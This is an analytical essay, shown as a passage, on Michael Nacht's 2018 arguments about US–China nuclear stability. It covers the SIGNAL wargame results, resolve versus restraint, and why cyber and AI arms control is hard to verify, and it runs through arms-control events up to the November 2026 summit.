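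China has also probably loaded more than 100 of its new missile silos, according to Breaking Defense. Silos cannot move, so they are an odd choice for a country worried about precise conventional weapons, unless it plans to give the attacker too many targets to hit or to launch before the silos are hit. Army Times (2025) reports that China has made progress on "early-warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. That would help the silo missiles survive but leave less time to check whether the alarm was real.

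In 2018 the United States was preparing to test a ship-based interceptor, the SM-3 IIA, against intercontinental missiles, and Nacht and colleagues predicted that China would call it a threat to its deterrent. The interceptor destroyed such a target in a test in November 2020. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a far more ambitious shield against attacks by major powers as well as rogue states. The shield, later named Golden Dome, would include interceptors in space. Earlier administrations had said that they would not try to negate China's deterrent, so this is the sort of step that Nacht and colleagues feared. The order came too late to have caused China's nuclear expansion of 2020 to 2024, but it could give China a reason to continue.

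Another judgement from 2018 now looks out of date. Nacht and colleagues described nuclear weapons as "essentially marginal" to the US rivalry with China, whereas they had been central to the Cold War. Trade and technology may still take up more of the two governments' time, but nuclear weapons are hard to call marginal when China has roughly tripled its stockpile in about four years and the United States is planning a national missile shield.

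China's larger nuclear arsenal may matter most through the stability–instability paradox. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the arsenal would deter the United States from escalating a conflict it was losing, as an analyst quoted in the monograph argued, they might be more willing to attack Taiwan without planning to use nuclear weapons. The overall danger of nuclear use could then rise because war had become more likely, even if nuclear use remained unlikely in any given war.

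### Can a wargame supply the missing evidence?

This reasoning rests on a few crises and a great deal of theory. Nacht helped to lead an attempt to get better data as a principal investigator on SIGNAL, an online wargame that Berkeley and the Sandia and Livermore laboratories released in 2019. He complained in *Bringing out the science of wargames* (Vu, 2019) that wargaming had had plenty of theory "and very little data". A traditional wargame brings a few officials together to play through one or two scenarios, so it mostly shows how those particular people behave. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018), a *Science* article that Nacht wrote with five others, proposed using online games to collect data from very large numbers of players, under conditions that researchers could repeat.

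SIGNAL has three players, each running an imaginary country on a map of hexagons for up to five rounds. Only two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players score points by building cities and bases, gathering resources and holding on to territory. In each round they first place tokens to show where they might act, which lets them threaten or bluff, and then choose which actions to carry out.

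In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, which Nacht did not co-author, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used the game to test whether more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, each of which destroyed six hexagons. In another 216 they also had precise low-yield weapons, each of which destroyed one hexagon, and weapons that disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The odds of nuclear use were about 2 percent higher with the extra weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

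The weapons may still make a difference, because the published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about a third in the odds to a rise of more than half. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, in which players could attack without fear of retaliation, the estimated increase was 24 percent, still not significant. In their survey, where people advised a leader through similar crises, the specialised weapons significantly increased escalation. People may advise a leader differently from how they act themselves when a rival can hit back.

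The players were also much readier to use nuclear weapons than real leaders have been. The paper's regression results imply that somebody used one in roughly 73 percent of the games with only high-yield weapons. No government has used one in war since 1945. Comparing two versions of the game might still be informative, but we can learn little about the real world from the overall rate.

SIGNAL has not yet tested Nacht's theory. The published experiment varied the types of nuclear warhead and gave both nuclear players the same arsenal, but his theory is about a country with few warheads facing one with good surveillance and missile defences. The team hoped to add drones and other emerging technologies, according to GCN (2019). A closer test would give one player a small arsenal, vary the other's defences, and count how often either player struck first.

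## What restraint, arms control and norms does he favour?

Nacht wants the United States to compete with China without making China doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He sets out this view most fully at the end of the 2018 China monograph, where he and his colleagues weigh three policies for the Trump administration and choose a mixture of resolve and restraint. They say less about arms control. They would welcome rules for space and cyberspace if both countries agreed to them and could check compliance, but they do not specify the rules in their recommendations.

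### Dominance, China's terms, or resolve with restraint

One policy would be to give up the goal of strategic stability and compete for dominance. The United States would build homeland missile defences that could stop even a large Chinese attack, and enough hypersonic and other precise weapons to threaten strategic targets all over China. It would add space and cyber weapons able to cripple China's economy as well as its armed forces, and perhaps new missiles of a kind that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Russia then banned. Nacht and colleagues accept that this might bring some military advantages but doubt they would last. China would build more advanced weapons of its own, and it might also move forces forward or become more secretive about what would provoke it. Nacht and colleagues also expect that the two governments would stop cooperating on trade, climate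 change and nuclear proliferation.

Washington could instead accept China's terms by joining it in a pledge of no first use and formally accepting mutual vulnerability. China might then slow its nuclear modernization and become more open about its forces. But China keeps its programme so secret that Americans might not notice a slowdown, and modernization would certainly not stop. Allies would see the agreement as a sign of American decline and worry that Washington would give in to Chinese blackmail.

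Nacht and his colleagues prefer a policy under which the United States and China would both go on modernizing but neither would seek a major new advantage. The United States would show resolve by keeping enough power in the region to defend its allies. It would show restraint by avoiding anything that destroyed China's confidence in its deterrent or looked like military coercion. It would also use dialogue to try to reach agreement with China on what stability requires.

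They acknowledge that restraint has risks. Beijing might see it as appeasement and test it. Allies might fear that the United States would abandon them in a crisis, and one or more might acquire nuclear weapons.

That fear would be much the same if Washington accepted China's terms. If China's deterrent works, American cities are vulnerable whether or not a president says so, and officials in Tokyo and Seoul can work that out. So on nuclear vulnerability, the two policies differ more in Washington's statements than in the weapons it builds. This still matters somewhat, because a formal declaration would be hard to take back. But Nacht and colleagues call Washington's refusal to accept or reject mutual vulnerability unhelpful, then choose a policy that continues the approach behind that refusal and leave the question to a dialogue that Beijing had turned down for years.

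### Why outspending China would fail

Some American strategists wanted to repeat the late Cold War method of competing in areas that the Soviet Union could not safely neglect but where it could not gain a lasting advantage, until the cost forced Moscow to change course. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, eight years after President Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defences. That timing is weak evidence that the method worked, because the Soviet economy had many other problems, but some advocates treat it as proof.

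Nacht and colleagues argue that the method is poorly suited to China, whatever its effect on the Soviet Union. Because China has a large, growing economy and world-class engineers, they find it hard to imagine a technical field in which the United States could get far enough ahead to make Beijing change its politics. The Communist Party also uses foreign provocations to stir up nationalism, so military pressure might strengthen the party's hold on the country.

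The size of a country's economy affects how long it can sustain an arms race. If, for example, a race costs each side $100 billion a year, a country with a $2 trillion economy spends 5 percent of its income on it and may have to give up, while one with a $20 trillion economy spends half a percent and can continue for decades. The argument would weaken if China's economy stalled, which Nacht and colleagues thought possible because of its debts and demographic pressures.

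They therefore want the United States to compete mainly in politics and economics, where both countries can gain if they negotiate fair rules. Conventional military competition comes next, because American promises to allies depend on it. They want the most caution with strategic weapons, including nuclear, space and cyber weapons and missile defence, because a mistake with these could be catastrophic.

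Even on conventional forces, they argue that the United States should not prepare for a major land war against China or seek weapons that China would see as a threat to its sovereignty. The second limit is hard to apply to Taiwan, because Beijing considers the island part of China and could object on those grounds to almost any weapon meant to defend it.

### How much restraint is enough?

The main rule is to avoid developments that would reduce the credibility of China's deterrent "as perceived by Beijing." Chinese perceptions are a sensible test, because a frightened government acts on what it believes, even if American engineers know otherwise. But the standard may be impossible to meet. Nacht and his colleagues report that Chinese security officials saw every change in American strategy as a step toward encircling China.

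A more usable rule is to avoid the weapons they associate with a bid for dominance. The 44 interceptors that the United States had in 2018 would comply, but the planned Golden Dome shield would not if it worked as intended. The United States also moved away from restraint on intermediate-range missiles when it left the INF Treaty in August 2019, ten months after the monograph came out.

Nacht had doubted another kind of restraint earlier in 2018. In the closing chapter of their volume on strategic latency, Davis and Nacht wrote that the United States had held back on modernizing its nuclear weapons partly in the hope that other countries would rely less on theirs, and that there was no evidence this had worked. This is consistent with the advice on China, because a country that will not follow a good example may still build fewer weapons if it feels less threatened. But China's nuclear expansion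 began well before Golden Dome, so leaving its deterrent alone is not enough to prevent a build-up.

### Would his own proposals provoke China?

Nacht and colleagues also suggest ways to keep disputes in Asia from turning into war. These include "low-level cyber operations" against China, in retaliation for its own actions short of war, and more missile defence in the region. Both seem likely to provoke the reaction Nacht and his colleagues fear.

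They admit the cyber operations would be somewhat provocative and might lead to escalation. Much depends on the targets. Leaking embarrassing files about corrupt officials would not threaten China's ability to retaliate, but breaking into a military communications network might. To leave China confident in its deterrent, the operations must at least avoid anything connected to nuclear command and control.

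Regional missile defence is a harder case. A Patriot battery guarding an air base in Japan cannot stop a missile flying to California, so in principle the United States can protect its allies without weakening China's deterrent. But according to Nacht and colleagues, China reacted strongly to the Obama administration's regional defences and only quietly to improvements in American homeland defence. If China cared only about its ability to hit the United States, one would expect nearly the opposite. China may have been more worried about losing the use of its regional missiles in a war over Taiwan, or about closer military ties between the United States and its allies.

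Regional and homeland missile defence have also become harder to tell apart. The layered system that Nacht and colleagues recommend includes Aegis ships, which can carry the SM-3 IIA interceptor. In a 2020 test, that interceptor hit an intercontinental-range target. A Chinese planner would have to consider what the ships could do, whatever purpose Washington gave for them.

Pressure may bring China to negotiate. Nacht and colleagues think that cyber operations could give Beijing a reason to discuss new codes of conduct, and that it might prefer talks on several issues to a military confrontation. China appeared to help with North Korea in 1994 after first refusing. In 2014 the US government accused five members of the Chinese military of hacking American companies, and in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi drafted an initiative on cooperation in cyberspace. The order of events suggests that pressure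 may have helped, but by 2018 Nacht and colleagues saw "negligible progress", so pressure may be less effective at changing China's behaviour after talks than at getting it to attend them.

### Rules for space and cyberspace

Nacht and colleagues would like "agreed and verifiable codes of conduct" to moderate competition in space and cyberspace. They also insist that the United States keep "parity, if not superiority" in both technologies. These aims are compatible in principle, because countries can keep advanced capabilities while agreeing to limit how they use them, for example by not attacking each other's satellites.

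In practice, two sides will find it hard to stop at parity when neither can measure it. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of some secret capability, each always believes the other has 20 percent more than it really has, and each builds up to match. Both go to 120, then 144, and after five rounds they have about 249 each, even though they were equal throughout and neither was trying to get ahead.

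Nacht and colleagues see space as an opportunity for arms control, but observe that Washington's desire to keep its advantages there severely limits American support for it. China and Russia called in 2008 for a treaty to prevent an arms race in space. Nacht and colleagues are also sceptical of China's intentions, because it was developing satellite jammers and directed-energy weapons while condemning the weaponization of space.

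Davis and Nacht were gloomier about norms in general. They thought even the established norms against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons faced a difficult future. Norms for nanotechnology, biology, cyberspace and space might be even harder to establish, because the great powers that used to champion global rules were becoming less willing and able to enforce them. Individuals and small groups could also do research that once required a state. They wrote that hopes for global governance of cyberspace seemed to have given way to a general desire to use cyber tools without restraint.

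Jennifer Snow, one of Davis and Nacht's contributors, suggested working with hackers and amateur scientists, who might police themselves and warn governments about dangerous research. Davis and Nacht summarize her idea with some interest, but ask whether these communities would uphold familiar ethical principles or develop their own.

Their pessimism is easier to reconcile with the China monograph than it first appears. A global norm needs someone to enforce it against everyone, whereas a code between two countries can rely on each side's ability to stop complying if the other cheats, as many arms control agreements do. But a bilateral code would not bind independent hackers, and in a crisis a government might mistake their work for its rival's.

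### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. A limit like this is practical because missiles are large, expensive and kept in silos, submarines and garages. Satellites can photograph many of the sites, and inspectors can visit and count.

Inspectors do not have to count everything. If a country declares 100 missiles and secretly puts an extra warhead on 10 of them, inspectors who check 20 missiles at random have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one violation. A government that knows this will usually decide that cheating is not worth the risk.

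The method fails for software because nobody knows how many copies there are. A country could delete a cyber weapon in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere. Showing the weapon to inspectors could also ruin it, since the other side could then fix the flaw it exploits. A country may also use the same program to test its own network for weaknesses and to attack a foreign one.

AI further complicates inspection. Inspectors might confirm that a command centre uses an AI system only to sort satellite images, but an update the following week could have it recommend targets. They would also need to know how officers use the system, because a rule requiring human approval achieves very little if officers follow it by approving every recommendation within seconds.

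Rules about conduct are easier to check than rules about possession, at least in space. Destroying a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track, and debris from China's 2007 test was still causing problems for spacecraft when Nacht and colleagues wrote. The United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct such tests, and other governments could readily detect a violation. A promise to stay out of nuclear command networks would be at least as valuable, but the victim might never discover that someone had broken it. Requiring rules to be verifiable is therefore reasonable in parts of space policy but may rule out nearly every useful rule in cyberspace.

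Biology falls somewhere in between. Laboratories are physical places, but much of the equipment and knowledge needed for a weapon also has medical uses, and the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system.

### Treaties and talks by late 2026

Nacht's 2018 texts predate the events below, so the comparisons that follow are not his. He and his co-authors did discuss Beijing's refusal to hold official talks on strategic stability and Washington's reluctance to limit space weapons. He and Davis also questioned whether military promises to keep humans in the loop would hold.

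New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep its main limits for a time, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a successor. Those six months passed without a new treaty. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Washington had broken off an earlier US–Russian dialogue on strategic stability over the invasion of Ukraine.

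Including China makes a treaty harder to design. An equal limit near the old 1,550 warheads would let China keep building for years, while a limit close to its present force would require it to accept permanent inferiority. Nacht and colleagues avoided this problem by recommending talks about what makes the relationship stable, which need not begin with numerical limits.

The nearest thing to a result from such talks came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, welcomes the agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but notes that it is not binding. He thinks automated launch is relatively easy to prohibit and worries more about AI in the systems that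 inform leaders. He wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

The 2024 pledge would fail Nacht and colleagues' test, since neither country can verify it. It may still be useful, because leaders have little reason to hand launch authority to a machine and so little temptation to cheat, and officials who oppose automation can cite the pledge in internal arguments. In the 1990s, the two countries made a similar promise not to target each other with nuclear weapons, which neither could verify because crews can retarget missiles quickly.

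Talks on nuclear weapons have gone badly. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China did not continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This counts against the idea that pressure brings China to negotiate, although Washington intended the arms to help Taiwan defend itself, not to win nuclear concessions. In 2026 officials from the two countries met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

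On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted in 1985. The full text, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing on AI, cyber or space weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders made no commitment to cut their arsenals and gave no time frame for the dialogue.

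It is still the sort of official conversation that Nacht and colleagues wanted and that Beijing used to refuse. In his remarks before the meeting, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association. He may not have dropped it, since Trump told Fox News that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, more than half of the American stockpile. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole (2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*) that he thought China had avoided committing itself to a three-way negotiation that it considers unfair.

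American pressure, including Golden Dome, may help explain why Xi agreed to a dialogue. China's larger arsenal is at least as plausible an explanation, because a country has less to fear from discussing its warheads when it has many.
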